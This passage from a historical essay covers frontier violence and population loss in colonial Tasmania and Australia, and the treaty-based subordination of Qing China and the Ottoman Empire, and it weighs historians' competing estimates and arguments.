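The first large clash came in May 1804 at Risdon Cove, near present-day Hobart, when a large group of Aboriginal men, women and children came over a hill hunting kangaroos. Soldiers fired on them, and the magistrate had a ship's cannon dragged up the hill and loaded with grapeshot. Officers reported two or three deaths. At an inquiry 26 years later, a convict who said he had been there testified that the soldiers had killed "a great many", and the harbour master put the number at 40 or 50. *Chronological List Of Known Colonial Frontier Massacre Sites* (Ryan, Debenham and colleagues, 2024) gives 30 deaths. Windschuttle doubts that the convict could have seen the shooting from where he said he was standing, and three later writers doubt that he was in Tasmania at the time. Since estimates range from 2 to 50 even for a shooting beside a British garrison,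 we can't expect exact numbers for attacks on remote camps at night.

For the next decade or so most colonists stayed near the coast. In 1815 there were still fewer than 2,000 of them, and Clements thinks only a few hundred had moved into the interior. Sheep were already a source of conflict there. In November 1815 Oyster Bay people from the east coast killed several hundred sheep (930, according to the colony's chaplain), and soldiers shot 17 to 22 Oyster Bay people in reprisal.

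Sheep farming then spread quickly. The government gave land to free immigrants who brought money to invest, and in 1823 alone it made more than a thousand grants. By then the island had about 200,000 sheep, which grazed mainly on the grasslands of the east and the midlands. Aboriginal people had kept these grasslands open by burning so that kangaroos would feed there. Settlers and their dogs also killed the kangaroos. A band that lost its hunting grounds could go hungry, move into a neighbour's country and risk a fight, or take food from the colonists.

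By 1824 Tasmania had 12,313 colonists, and over half of them lived outside the districts around the two main towns. Clements estimates that about 1,000 Aboriginal people were left in the eastern half of the island. Colonists outnumbered them by about six to one in the interior, and by the height of the war the ratio was around 100 to one.

The Black War, which Clements dates from 1824 to 1831, had no battles. Aboriginal bands attacked huts by day to resist the invasion, avenge earlier wrongs, and get food and blankets. Colonists crept up on Aboriginal campfires at night. At least 450 colonists were killed or wounded. Clements thinks a shortage of women caused much of the colonists' early violence. Male colonists outnumbered female colonists by about six to one in 1822, and stockmen in remote huts abducted Aboriginal women, whose relatives then took revenge. Later, colonists killed mainly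 out of revenge and fear.

### Martial law, the Black Line and removal

George Arthur, who governed the colony from 1824 to 1836, at first told colonists to treat Aboriginal people as British subjects, but he had few ways of enforcing this in the interior. In April 1828 he ordered Aboriginal people to leave the settled districts unless they had a pass. Most could not have known about the order, let alone obtained a pass. In November he declared martial law, which lasted more than three years and allowed soldiers to shoot Aboriginal people in those districts without fear of prosecution. From February 1830 he offered £5 for each adult captured alive and £2 for each child.

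In October 1830 Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur launched the Black Line, an operation meant to end the war. About 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers formed a cordon across the settled districts and walked south-east for weeks, hoping to drive the remaining Aboriginal bands onto a peninsula. They captured two people and killed two. The lawyer Joseph Gellibrand had warned a public meeting in Hobart shortly before the operation that the colony was about to begin "a war of extermination", in which it would have to destroy the innocent with the guilty.

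A small negotiating party then succeeded where the cordon had failed. George Augustus Robinson, a Hobart builder with strong religious convictions, had been travelling through the bush since early 1830 with Aboriginal envoys, including a young woman named Truganini. On the last day of 1831 they met the survivors of the Oyster Bay and Big River peoples, who had done much of the fighting. Only 26 remained, including one child. They agreed to go with Robinson to see Governor Arthur, who within weeks sent them to an island in Bass Strait.

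The historian Henry Reynolds, who supervised Clements's thesis, thinks the exiles had agreed to stop fighting in return for promises, including eventual return to their own country. If he is right, the government broke a treaty. Nobody wrote the terms down, but in 1846 eight of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria and described an agreement with Arthur, which makes it hard to see the removal as a simple surrender.

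Robinson spent most of the next three years bringing in other groups, including peoples of the west coast, whose land few settlers wanted. He persuaded some and took others at gunpoint. About 200 people eventually went into exile, most of them to Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island that opened in 1833. Officials there tried to turn them into Christian farmers. Many lived in damp, crowded huts and ate poor rations, and most died of influenza, pneumonia or tuberculosis. In 1847 the government moved the 47 survivors to Oyster Cove, a disused convict station south of Hobart, where most died within about a decade.

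### Killing, disease, abduction and lost births

Colonists' violence was probably the main cause of Aboriginal deaths in the east during the war. The Conversation's *Noted works* gives Clements's later estimate that colonists killed more than 600 of the roughly 1,000 Aboriginal people in the war zone. He had to estimate the number because many killings went unrecorded. Honest History's *The Black War*, a short description of his 2014 book, puts violent deaths between 1825 and 1831 at close to 200 Britons and 1,000 Aboriginal people. The Aboriginal figure can't be right if only about 1,000 Aboriginal people lived in the war zone, since some survived to surrender. If 600 is about right, colonists killed more than half of the Aboriginal population there in seven years and lost around 1 percent of their own.

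The war explains much less of the decline across the whole island. If several hundred people lived in the west in 1824, the total population was perhaps 1,500. It had therefore already fallen by more than half if Clements's estimate of 3,500 is right, or by nearly four-fifths if Ryan's 7,000 is. The causes of this earlier loss are unclear. Colonists recorded no smallpox in Tasmania and very few other outbreaks before the late 1820s, but few of them ever saw the interior, so they could easily have missed an epidemic of a disease new to the island.

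Disease killed most of the exiles at Wybalenna. Colonists' violence had driven them there, and the government kept them in crowded quarters far from their usual food. As in the missions of New Mexico, it is hard to separate the infections from the colonisers' actions as causes of death.

Sealers began abducting Aboriginal women before the colony was founded. According to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, sealers reached the Furneaux Islands, off the north-east coast, in 1798. Over the next three decades they took dozens of women from the northern and eastern coasts to hunt seals and live with them. Some women went in exchanges arranged by their communities, but sealers seized many by force. By 1830, about 70 Aboriginal men and only a handful of women reportedly remained in the north-east.

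Removing women shrinks a population by much more than the number taken, because fewer children are born. If sealers take 40 women from a band of 50 men and 50 women, the band loses 40 percent of its members, but births fall by 80 percent. In Tasmania, venereal disease also left many women infertile, and families who had to move every night could rarely keep infants alive. At Wybalenna there were very few births, and most of the babies died. A people can die out in a couple of generations this way even if nobody kills the adults.

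### The myth of extinction

When Truganini died in 1876, newspapers reported the death of the last Tasmanian. Many Europeans already believed that "primitive" races were bound to disappear, and Tasmania became their standard example. The Tasmanian Museum displayed her skeleton from 1904 to 1947, although she had asked for a burial that would keep her body from scientists.

The claim that Truganini was the last Aboriginal Tasmanian was false even for people with no European ancestors, because some of the Tasmanian women sealers had taken to Kangaroo Island, off South Australia, outlived her. It also left out everyone of mixed descent. Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at Wybalenna and died in 1905, had eleven children and recorded songs in her own language on wax cylinders. On the islands of Bass Strait, the descendants of sealers and Aboriginal women formed a community that still hunted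 seabirds and made shell necklaces. Officials called them "half-castes", and twentieth-century governments used the claim of extinction to reject their claims to land. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, though some have ancestors from the mainland.

Ryan also rejects the older belief that thousands of years of isolation had already doomed the Tasmanians, citing evidence that their numbers were growing when the British arrived. Tasmania still counts as a case of destruction, because by 1835 no self-governing Aboriginal society remained on the main island. But Aboriginal Tasmanians did not become extinct, so it is wrong to cite them as a precedent for human extinction.

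### The dispute over numbers and intent

Windschuttle's 2002 book, *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History*, started a fierce public argument about these events. He checked other historians' footnotes, including Ryan's, and found some errors. He accepted only about 120 killings of Aboriginal people by colonists as plausible, blamed most of the other deaths on disease, and described Aboriginal attacks as crime rather than war. The biographical article *Keith Windschuttle* quotes his argument that people who thought the land was exclusively theirs would not have waited more than twenty years to act.

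The population figures largely counter that argument. For much of the first twenty years, few colonists lived in the interior, so most bands had little to resist. War began almost as soon as settlers took the grasslands in large numbers.

His count of killings is useful as a minimum, but it can't be a reliable total. Officials usually investigated when a colonist died, but a stockman who shot into an Aboriginal camp at night had good reason to keep quiet and may not have known how many people he hit. Clements's estimate of 600 is more realistic because it allows for such deaths, though nobody can check how many there were.

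Clements accuses Windschuttle of "imperial apologetics", but he also thinks that historians sympathetic to Aboriginal people portray helpless victims and heartless killers in a way that explains neither side. Ryan places more weight on organised massacres than Clements does, and in *'The long shadow of remembrance'* she traces the argument over them back to 1835. Ryan and Clements disagree with each other much less than either does with Windschuttle, since both think that colonists killed hundreds of people and that Aboriginal people fought a war to defend themselves.

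Whether to call this genocide depends mainly on intent. The 1948 United Nations Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, including killing and imposing deadly living conditions, committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The death of nearly a whole people is not genocide without that intent, and a group can suffer genocide even if most of its members survive.

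In *An Indelible Stain?* (2001), Reynolds concluded that Arthur's colonial government wanted to defeat Aboriginal resistance, not to exterminate the people. Arthur paid for live captives and for Robinson's missions, which would make little sense if he had wanted extermination. The book's title comes from a letter of November 1830 in which the British colonial secretary warned Arthur that a policy aimed at extinction would leave "an indelible stain" on the government's reputation.

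Wybalenna is harder to defend. In 1831 the colony's chief justice warned that Aboriginal people confined to an island would pine away. Arthur replied that even if they did, it was better for them to die there, treated kindly, than in a continuing war. He went ahead although he expected that many might die. Under the Genocide Convention, his decision probably falls short of intent to destroy them, although some genocide scholars would give intent less weight when the result is so easy to foresee.

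Some colonists openly demanded extermination, and men who surrounded a camp and tried to kill everyone in it intended to destroy at least that group. The term "genocide" therefore fits some of the killers better than it fits Arthur's policy. Either way, settlers took the grasslands, and the independent societies that had lived there were gone within a decade or so. This happened without a central plan to destroy them, and under a governor who had orders to prevent their extinction.

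### Massacres on the mainland

Settlement of the mainland began at Sydney in 1788 and took more than a century to reach the far north. Estimates of the Aboriginal population in 1788 range from about 300,000 to a million. By 1900, around 100,000 were left. Smallpox and other infections probably killed more of them than settlers did, but historians disagree about the proportions because both death tolls are uncertain.

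The most careful record of the violence is an online map by Ryan's team at the University of Newcastle. The team defined a frontier massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. They chose six because foraging groups often had about twenty members, so losing six left the survivors less able to find food, have children or defend themselves. They graded the evidence for each site from one star to three and generally used the lowest death toll when sources gave a range.

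The final version of the University of Newcastle's map of colonial frontier massacres, from November 2024, has 438 sites and at least 10,657 deaths. An earlier version had fewer sites but more deaths (11,257). The total fell mainly because the team reduced some very high figures that rested on late and weak sources. Colonists were the victims in only 13 of the massacres, and the university's *Australia's frontier violence exposed* gives a total of 168 non-Aboriginal deaths. Police, soldiers or other government agents took part in about half of the massacres. Killers were convicted and hanged for only one massacre, at Myall Creek in 1838.

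The average number of people killed in a massacre rose from 21 to 27 after 1860, when breech-loading rifles replaced muskets. A musket could fire three shots in 45 seconds over about 73 metres, and the shooter had to stand to load it. The new rifles had a range of about 274 metres and could be loaded lying down. The widening technological gap made attacks on camps deadlier, just as it made African armies so easy to defeat.

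Connor (2020), in *The Shoddy Research Behind the Massacre Maps*, attacked an earlier version of the map in *Quadrant*, a conservative magazine that Windschuttle had edited. He checked 30 sites in western Victoria and found that 27 cited the same book, which he considers careless. In one case the book's author had dated an 1838 witness statement to 1840, and the map listed a single fight as two massacres at different places. The map's team later merged some duplicate sites during a general review. Counting seven deaths twice makes almost no difference to a total above 10,000. The reliance on one book is a more serious weakness, because its errors could affect many sites in that district.

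The map also leaves out many deaths, because colonists often killed people one or two at a time and those killings don't meet the definition. Most historians therefore treat the map's total as a minimum for frontier killing as a whole.

### Estimating deaths in Queensland

The highest estimates come from Queensland, where the government ran the Native Mounted Police from the mid-nineteenth century. Pagels et al. (2024) describe it as a cheap and effective force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers, which used men from one part of the colony against people in another. As in Mexico, the colonisers exploited divisions among the people they faced, but the troopers had less choice than the Tlaxcalans. Officials released some from prison in return for service and threatened others, and many volunteers had few other ways to survive.

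Evans and Ørsted–Jensen (2014), in *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, used records of the force's camps and patrols to estimate how many people it killed. Their calculation comes down to a multiplication:

deaths = years of camp operation × patrols per year × average deaths per patrol

The Wild Geese's *Estimating Frontier War Casualties* criticises the estimate of about 41,000 deaths but sets out how it was calculated. It lists 84 camps that operated for a combined 596 years and each sent out about ten patrols a year, which gives 5,960 patrols. The estimate therefore implies an average of nearly seven deaths per patrol. The researchers who made it also estimated deaths from other frontier violence, and a news article copied by News Sniffer gives their total for Queensland as at least 65,180 from the 1820s to the early 1900s.

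The average per patrol is the weakest number in the calculation, and small changes to it have large effects on the result. Officers often wrote only that they had "dispersed" a group, and most of the government's files on the force are missing. If clashes with many deaths were more likely to appear in surviving records than quiet patrols, the average is too high.

| Average deaths per patrol | Deaths from 5,960 patrols |
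|---|---|
| 2 | About 12,000 |
| 4 | About 24,000 |
| 6.9 | About 41,000 |

A later archaeological project found that 150 camps with reliable dates stayed open for an average of 13 years, not the seven that Evans and Ørsted–Jensen assumed. *Our mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland*, published in The Conversation, reports that this could raise the number of people killed by the police to over 60,000. But deaths would rise in proportion to the extra years only if patrols killed at the same rate throughout a camp's life. The researchers take 13 years as roughly the time needed to suppress resistance in a district, so the later years were probably less deadly.

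Mark Finnane and Jonathan Richards reject the high totals, according to Griffith University's *Speculating about genocide*. They find errors in the counting and think the other researchers underestimated how unrepresentative the surviving records are. Their criticism carries more weight than Windschuttle's because neither man doubts that colonists killed large numbers of people. Richards wrote a history of the Native Police and worked on Queensland sites for the first version of the massacre map. Both men recommend detailed local studies instead of a single total for the colony, which is sensible, though it leaves the overall toll unknown. Most of the serious estimates fall between the low tens of thousands and about 60,000.

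The case for calling the killings genocide may be stronger in Queensland than in Tasmania, because for decades the Queensland government paid a force whose regular work included killing Aboriginal people in their camps. Raymond Evans, who produced the estimate of 41,000 deaths with Ørsted–Jensen, applies the term to northern Australia as a whole in *Genocide in Northern Australia, 1824–1928* (2023). Others would say that the government wanted obedience and land, and stopped the patrols when it had them.

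In much of the north, the violence declined as cattle owners began to use the survivors as workers. Cattle stations needed skilled riders who knew the country, and few white workers wanted to live there. Owners let Aboriginal families camp on the stations and paid them in food, clothing and tobacco to muster cattle and do domestic work on land that had been theirs. This change fits the argument about land and labour, but the need for workers did not end violence by owners and police. In 1928 a police party killed at least 31 people, and probably many more, around Coniston station in the Northern Territory, after an Aboriginal man had killed a white dingo trapper.

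## Subordination without conquest: Qing China and the Ottoman Empire

Settlers in Tasmania wanted land and had little use for the people living on it. The foreign merchants and bankers who pushed into China and the Ottoman Empire wanted customers and interest payments, so they needed a government that could keep order and collect taxes. Both empires kept their own rulers, armies and diplomats into the twentieth century. But foreign powers limited the empires' import duties, ran separate courts for foreigners, and eventually took much of the empires' tax revenue to pay foreign creditors.

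Subordination of this kind tended to reinforce itself. A government that lost a war or failed to pay its debts signed an agreement restricting its tariffs and its power to try or tax foreigners. It then had less money for soldiers and officials, which made another defeat or default, and so another agreement, more likely. In China this cycle ran slowly for fifty years and then very fast after 1895. In the Ottoman Empire, borrowing and the loss of provinces did more damage than the limits on tariffs.

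### The treaties with China, 1842–1901

The Treaty of Nanjing ended the First Opium War in August 1842. It opened five *treaty ports*, where foreigners could live and trade under the authority of their own consuls. Further agreements over the next two years fixed China's tariffs and introduced *extraterritoriality*, the right of foreigners to be tried under their own country's law. Most later treaties widened these terms. The sums in the table are in silver, and a tael was about 37 grams.

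| Agreement | What led to it | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing, 1842 | First Opium War | Five open ports, Hong Kong to Britain, 21 million silver dollars |
| Treaties with Britain (1843), the United States and France (1844) | Talks after the war | Duties of about 5 percent, extraterritoriality, most-favoured-nation status |
| Tianjin and Beijing, 1858–1860 | Second Opium War | About ten more ports, foreign diplomats in Beijing, 16 million taels |
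| Chefoo, 1876 | Killing of a British official near the Burmese border | More open ports and an indemnity |
| Shimonoseki, 1895 | Defeat by Japan | Taiwan to Japan, foreign factories in the ports, 200 million taels |
| Leases of 1898 | Germany's seizure of Jiaozhou Bay | Naval bases for Germany, Russia, Britain and France |
| Boxer Protocol, 1901 | Siege of the foreign legations in Beijing | 450 million taels, foreign garrisons between Beijing and the sea |

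*Most-favoured-nation* clauses made each treaty much more harmful to China than it looked. A power with such a clause gained any privilege that China later granted to another power. If ten powers with these clauses each won one new privilege, each would hold all ten. Britain and France did the fighting in the Second Opium War, but Russia and the United States also signed treaties at Tianjin. The clauses also made the terms hard to undo, because China had to persuade every power to give up a privilege before any of them would.

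Extraterritoriality worked through consular courts. If a British sailor stabbed a shopkeeper in Shanghai, a British court tried him under British law. A Chinese merchant who wanted to recover a debt from an American had to sue before the American consul. Qing negotiators did not see this as a large concession in 1843. Their predecessors had long let foreign traders discipline one another, and the negotiators had in mind a few hundred merchants in five ports. By 1900 there were dozens of ports, and missionaries all over the interior were using their protected status to support converts in lawsuits. Officials also found it hard to tax people they couldn't take to court.

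The tariff limit probably did little harm at first, because China's official duties had already been low before 1842, although unofficial charges made trade more expensive. But the treaties set most duties as a fixed amount of silver per item, so the real rate fell when prices rose, and the Qing got no general revision between 1858 and 1902. The Qing also could not raise duties to protect new industries or respond to an emergency, as other governments did.

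Civil war did the Qing state far more harm than the early indemnities, which did not ruin it. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed perhaps 20 million people and forced the Qing to let provincial governors raise their own armies and taxes. *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson 1953) treats the rebellion as a sign of the strain that foreign pressure had put on Chinese society. The First Opium War and the opening of new ports disrupted the south, but population growth, poverty and official corruption might well have produced a large revolt without them.

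After Japan defeated the Qing in 1895, the indemnity it imposed, together with a payment of 30 million taels for returning a peninsula in Manchuria, came to more than twice the central government's annual revenue. The Qing could pay only by borrowing from European banks. The empire was now visibly weak, and foreign powers claimed *spheres of influence*, regions in which one of them had priority in railways, mines and loans. Russia claimed Manchuria, Germany Shandong, Britain the Yangzi valley and France the southwest. Chinese officials still governed these regions, except for the leased ports.

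In 1900 the Qing court backed the Boxers, a popular movement that was killing missionaries and Chinese Christians, and declared war on the foreign powers. An army from eight countries took Beijing that August. The indemnity the powers then imposed was more than four times the government's annual revenue, and interest over 39 years brought the total to 982 million taels. China never paid the full amount, because several governments later cancelled or returned part of their share. Even so, the payments used up money the Qing needed for the schools and new army they had just begun to build.

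### The foreign-run customs service

Foreigners began to run China's customs almost by accident. In September 1853 rebels captured Shanghai and drove out the customs collectors. The foreign consuls feared that the treaty system would break down if nobody assessed duties, so in 1854 they appointed inspectors as a temporary measure. Local Qing officials kept the arrangement after the rebels had gone, and Beijing adopted it for all the treaty ports after 1860 (Horowitz, *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*).

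The first inspector general, Horatio Nelson Lay, overestimated his authority. He bought a fleet of gunboats for the Qing but agreed in writing with its British commander that the fleet would take orders only from Lay. Beijing dismissed him in 1863 and sent the ships back. His successor, Robert Hart, ran the service for more than forty years and told his staff that it was "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service".

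Hart's staff only assessed the duties, which merchants paid to Chinese banks. This left fewer chances for theft, and the reports from each port gave Beijing better control over this tax than over any other. Customs revenue grew from about 8 million taels in 1865 to over 22 million in 1894. Horowitz finds that this revenue paid for much of the Qing effort to build modern arsenals and ships, and secured the loans for a campaign to retake Xinjiang in the far west. For thirty years the treaty system limited the rate of duty but helped the central government collect it, which suggests that not every treaty simply weakened the state.

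The same efficiency made the customs ideal security for foreign loans. After 1895 Beijing pledged most of the revenue to bondholders and indemnity payments, and Britain obtained a promise that the next inspector general would be British. When revolution broke out in 1911, Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, agreed with the foreign diplomats that the service would collect the duties itself and hold the money for China's creditors. Aglen later wrote that the service rested in the last resort "not on the Government but on the foreign powers". He also refused to promote Chinese staff to senior posts, although by then many had the education and languages the work required.

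Moraitis's *Robert Hart and his Loyalties, Neither Chinese Nor British* describes Hart as both a servant of the dynasty and an agent of Western influence. He could be both without much difficulty while the Chinese government was solvent. Once it had creditors to pay, the head of the customs had to choose whose interests came first, and Aglen chose the creditors'.

### Ottoman privileges, loans and default

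The Ottoman Empire had granted foreigners similar privileges while it was still strong. In the sixteenth century its sultans issued *capitulations*, grants that let French, English and other merchants trade at low duties and settle disputes before their own consuls. The sultans wanted the trade and could, in principle, withdraw the grants. As European states grew stronger, they began to treat the capitulations as binding treaties. Foreigners in the empire eventually escaped many taxes as well as the local courts, and some Ottoman Christians and Jews acquired foreign protection to share these advantages.

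In 1838 the empire signed a trade convention with Britain that abolished state monopolies and set duties of 5 percent on imports and 12 percent on exports. Gallagher and Robinson list it among the treaties through which Britain opened weaker states to its trade. But the sultan, Mahmud II, had his own reasons to sign. He needed British support against Muhammad Ali, the rebellious governor of Egypt, and Ali's army depended on the profits of such monopolies. The convention raised the import duty, which had been 3 percent. Its main drawback for the empire was that the government could no longer use monopolies and special wartime duties to raise money quickly.

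Many historians treat the convention as the start of the Ottoman economy's dependence on Europe. Murat Birdal doubts this in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*, because foreign trade stagnated after the 1870s and grew again in the 1890s, which a treaty signed in 1838 can't easily explain. He thinks the real limit on trade was that most farmers produced for themselves and had no railway to carry a surplus to market.

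Debt did more than tariffs to bring foreign control. The Ottoman government took its first foreign loan in 1854, to pay for the Crimean War, and borrowed almost every year until the early 1870s. It spent much of the money on building palaces and covering budget deficits, and it pledged the same revenues to successive lenders. In October 1875 it announced that it would pay only half the interest in cash, and the next year it stopped paying altogether.

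War with Russia followed in 1877. Birdal reports that in the peace settlement the empire lost 82,000 square miles and 4.5 million people in Europe alone, and with them about £4.75 million a year in revenue. The lost revenue was around a fifth of what the treasury had expected to collect in 1874–75. By 1881 the unpaid debt, with arrears, stood at nearly £253 million, about eleven times the revenue expected for 1874–75.

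### The Public Debt Administration

At the Congress of Berlin in 1878, the powers recommended an international commission to supervise Ottoman finances. The commission's members would have represented governments, and the Porte (the Ottoman government) feared that it would end the empire's sovereignty. The Porte therefore tried to settle with the lenders first. In 1879 it handed six taxes to a group of Istanbul bankers, who would repay themselves before passing the rest to foreign bondholders. The bondholders were furious, and the British and French governments protested.

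The Porte then invited the bondholders to Istanbul, and in December 1881 it issued the Decree of Muharrem, which cut the debt to about £106 million. In return, until it had repaid the debt, it gave up the revenue from salt, tobacco, spirits, stamps, fish and silk, along with some payments from former provinces. A new body, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, collected the money. Its council had two French members, one each from Germany, Austria and Italy, one representing British and Dutch lenders, and one Ottoman. Bondholders, banks and a chamber of commerce chose the foreign members, so the council was officially private, although its members had close ties to their governments.

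The Administration soon took on work beyond its original purpose. Investors trusted it more than the treasury, so when the government sought a new loan or guaranteed a foreign railway company's profits, it pledged further taxes and let the Administration collect or supervise them. According to Birdal, by 1898 the Administration collected over £1 million more outside the decree than under it. Several of its council members also sat on the boards of railway companies that benefited from these guarantees.

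The June 1914 budget allotted the Administration about 14 million of an expected 28.2 million liras, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. The army, navy and gendarmerie needed another 8.5 million, which left less than 6 million for everything else, and the budget was in deficit. The Administration's half share slightly overstates the government's loss, because since 1903 the government had received three-quarters of any surplus on the revenues it gave up in 1881. But it could not easily raise more elsewhere. It needed the powers' consent even to increase import duties from 8 to 11 percent, and Britain held this up until 1907, partly because it feared the money would help build a German railway to Baghdad.

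Foreign control also brought benefits. After 1881, the government could borrow at lower interest rates, and average foreign direct investment rose from about £0.5 million a year to £2 million. In districts along the Anatolian railway, the tax on harvests rose by 114 percent between 1889 and 1914, compared with 63 percent across the empire. Historians disagree about whether the extra tax covered the guarantees the government paid the railway company. Foreign joint-stock companies brought £64 million into the empire and sent home £54 million in profits. Birdal concludes that the Administration both served European imperialism and modernised the economy. I think he is right, and the debt reduction of nearly 60 percent is another reason not to see the settlement as simple plunder. A government that owed eleven years' revenue would have had to accept some kind of supervision from any lender.

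### Why no power annexed them

British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, and a Russian army stopped just outside Istanbul in 1878. But winning a war was much easier than governing afterwards. China had around 400 million people, more than British India, and no foreign power had built an army and tax system there like those the British used to rule India. A European government that annexed China would have had to pay for defence, police and famine relief to obtain trade it could already get by treaty.

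The powers also limited one another's gains. Britain and France fought Russia in the 1850s partly to keep it from dominating the Ottoman Empire, and in 1878 the other powers made Russia give up some of its gains. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France forced Japan to return the Manchurian peninsula it had just won. Rivalry protected the centre of each empire better than the edges, though. France took Tunisia in 1881, Italy took Libya in 1911–12, and Russia had acquired about a million square kilometres of Qing territory by 1860. After Germany seized a Chinese port in 1897, Russia, Britain and France each demanded one too, so as not to fall behind.

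Foreign creditors benefited from a functioning government. Soon after their war with the Qing ended in 1860, Britain and France began helping the dynasty fight the Taiping rebels. Gallagher and Robinson note that the British government saw Chinese weakness as an embarrassment rather than an opportunity, and worked to prop up the regime. In 1870 the foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, called British interests in China "strictly commercial".

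In Egypt, still formally an Ottoman province, this arrangement collapsed. Foreign loans had bankrupted its ruler, the khedive, and in the late 1870s British and French controllers took charge of his finances. Their spending cuts and influence helped to provoke a revolt led by an army officer, Ahmed Urabi. The khedive could then no longer guarantee repayment to the bondholders or the security of the Suez Canal. Britain invaded in 1882, planning to restore him and leave, but the invasion destroyed what authority his government still had, and British troops stayed for over seventy years. Egypt was also much smaller than China, and disorder in Egypt alarmed London far more because the canal was on Britain's route to India.

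### Informal empire

Gallagher and Robinson used cases like these to argue that historians had misunderstood British expansion by studying only the territories Britain formally ruled. Much of the expansion was *informal empire*, in which Britain used treaties, loans and occasional force to control places it did not rule. They summed up the policy as "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". On this view, China, the Ottoman Empire and Argentina belong in the same history as India, and Egypt moved from informal to formal empire when its government failed.

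Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, shows that historians in the 1930s already used the term "informal empire" for a purely economic sphere, and that Gallagher and Robinson added political power to its meaning. Critics have objected ever since that this stretches the word "empire" too far. D. C. M. Platt questioned whether mid-Victorian governments had any such policy, and Martin Lynn, who studied West Africa, asked whether informal imperialism amounts to imperialism "in any real sense". Anthony Hopkins thinks the term is now indispensable to historians but of limited use.

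Critics are right that "informal empire" covers very different situations. Argentina owed British investors a great deal of money but, unlike China, set its own tariffs and tried British residents in its own courts. "Semi-colonial subordination" is a narrower category because it requires the loss of particular powers, and we can check whether a government had them. But Gallagher and Robinson were right that Britain preferred influence to rule wherever influence was enough, so the absence of a British governor in Beijing is little evidence of how well China had resisted.

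### Reform and room to manoeuvre

Recent work gives both governments a larger part in what happened than older histories do, which often portray them as passive victims or hopeless conservatives. Şen, in *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)*, argues that Ottoman officials shaped the Administration alongside the bondholders and foreign governments. The Ottoman government had some success. For six years it played groups of bondholders against one another while they quarrelled over whose securities should be paid first, and it then got a private council instead of an official commission.

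Both states also had old weaknesses that foreigners did not cause. *Ottoman state finances in European perspective, 1500–1914* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2010) finds that Ottoman central revenue fell behind that of other European states in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries because tax farmers and other intermediaries kept so much of the tax. Nineteenth-century reformers brought more of this money to the centre. After the debt settlement, according to *The Economic Policy of the Ottoman Empire (1876-1922)*, Sultan Abdul Hamid and the Young Turks who overthrew him tried to increase what the population could afford to pay, so they would not have to keep borrowing.

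The Qing recovered more from the crisis of the 1850s than most foreigners expected. They crushed the Taiping, retook Xinjiang in the 1870s, and in 1881 persuaded Russia to return most of a border district it had occupied. In 1906 they put the customs service under a new Chinese bureau to reduce the service's influence, and ignored diplomats' protests. But neither the Qing nor the Ottoman government could reform fast enough to match its rivals, and each new war took money from reforms meant to prevent further defeats.

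### How the two regimes ended

The Ottomans announced the end of the capitulations in September 1914, while the European powers were fighting one another. They then joined the war on Germany's side and lost. With Germany beaten and Russia in revolution, the rivalry that had protected the empire was gone. In the 1920 Treaty of Sèvres, the victors planned to divide much of Anatolia as well as the Arab provinces. Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected the treaty. Their army defeated a Greek invasion in 1922, and Britain and France did not want another war. The Treaty of Lausanne (1923) abolished the capitulations and ended foreign control over Turkish taxes, although Turkey had to leave its tariffs almost unchanged until 1929 and kept paying its share of the Ottoman debt until 1954.

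China recovered its powers more gradually. Germany and Austria lost their privileges when China entered the First World War in 1917, and the Soviet Union gave up Russia's in 1924. In 1928 the Nationalist Party, which had reunited much of the country, persuaded the United States to recognise China's right to set its own tariffs, and the other powers followed by 1930. Customs revenue nearly tripled between 1928 and 1931. Part of the increase came from a fall in the value of silver, but its size suggests the old tariff limit was by then costing China a great deal.

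Britain and the United States gave up extraterritoriality in treaties signed on 11 January 1943, when China was their ally against Japan. This changed little in practice, because Japan had occupied most of the treaty ports. Britain did not return Hong Kong until 1997.

### Which outcome they count as

China fits the category of semi-colonial subordination for about a century from 1843. That is too long to count as retained independence, which allows only for losses that a society soon reverses. China's condition varied greatly during that century. In the 1870s the Qing could still fight distant wars and dismiss a foreign customs chief. After 1901 they had foreign garrisons near the capital and debts that would outlast the dynasty. Qing subjects in Taiwan instead came under Japanese colonial rule in 1895.

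The Ottoman Empire is harder to place because it broke up, and a single entry for "Turkey" hides the different outcomes of its parts. Its central government was semi-colonial until the First World War. Egypt, Tunisia, Libya and most of the Arab provinces came under European rule, and the empire ceased to exist in 1922. Yet Turkey emerged with control of its own tariffs, courts and finances, and Greeks, Serbs and Bulgarians had gained independence through the same defeats that weakened the sultans.

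On balance, Qing China and the Ottoman Empire count as losers if the measure is whether a society kept control of its own affairs, but not if the measure is whether it became a colony. The choice of measure matters mainly when outcomes are weighted by population, because China was so large.

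## How Japan, Siam and Ethiopia kept their independence

In the 1850s Japan and Siam signed treaties much like those imposed on Qing China, and in 1889 Ethiopia signed one that Italy interpreted as giving it control of Ethiopia's foreign policy. All three governments still controlled their heartlands in 1914. Good leadership and early reform, which popular accounts usually credit, do not fully explain this. Burma, Madagascar, Egypt and Hawaii also had capable rulers who hired foreign advisers and bought modern weapons, and all four lost their independence between 1882 and 1898.

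### Japan, 1853–1911

In 1850 Japan had no national army or treasury. The shogun, a hereditary military ruler, governed only about 15 percent of the country directly, and some 260 lords ran the rest with their own soldiers, taxes and laws. *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2017) describes Japan as a league of small states. For two centuries the shoguns had admitted only Dutch and Chinese ships, almost all of them at Nagasaki.

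Those ships brought news of China's defeat in the First Opium War, and in 1842 the shogunate withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign vessels. So when Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into Edo Bay in July 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports, Japan's rulers had some idea of what might happen if they refused. Perry returned with a larger squadron in 1854, and Japan agreed to open two ports where American ships could take on supplies.

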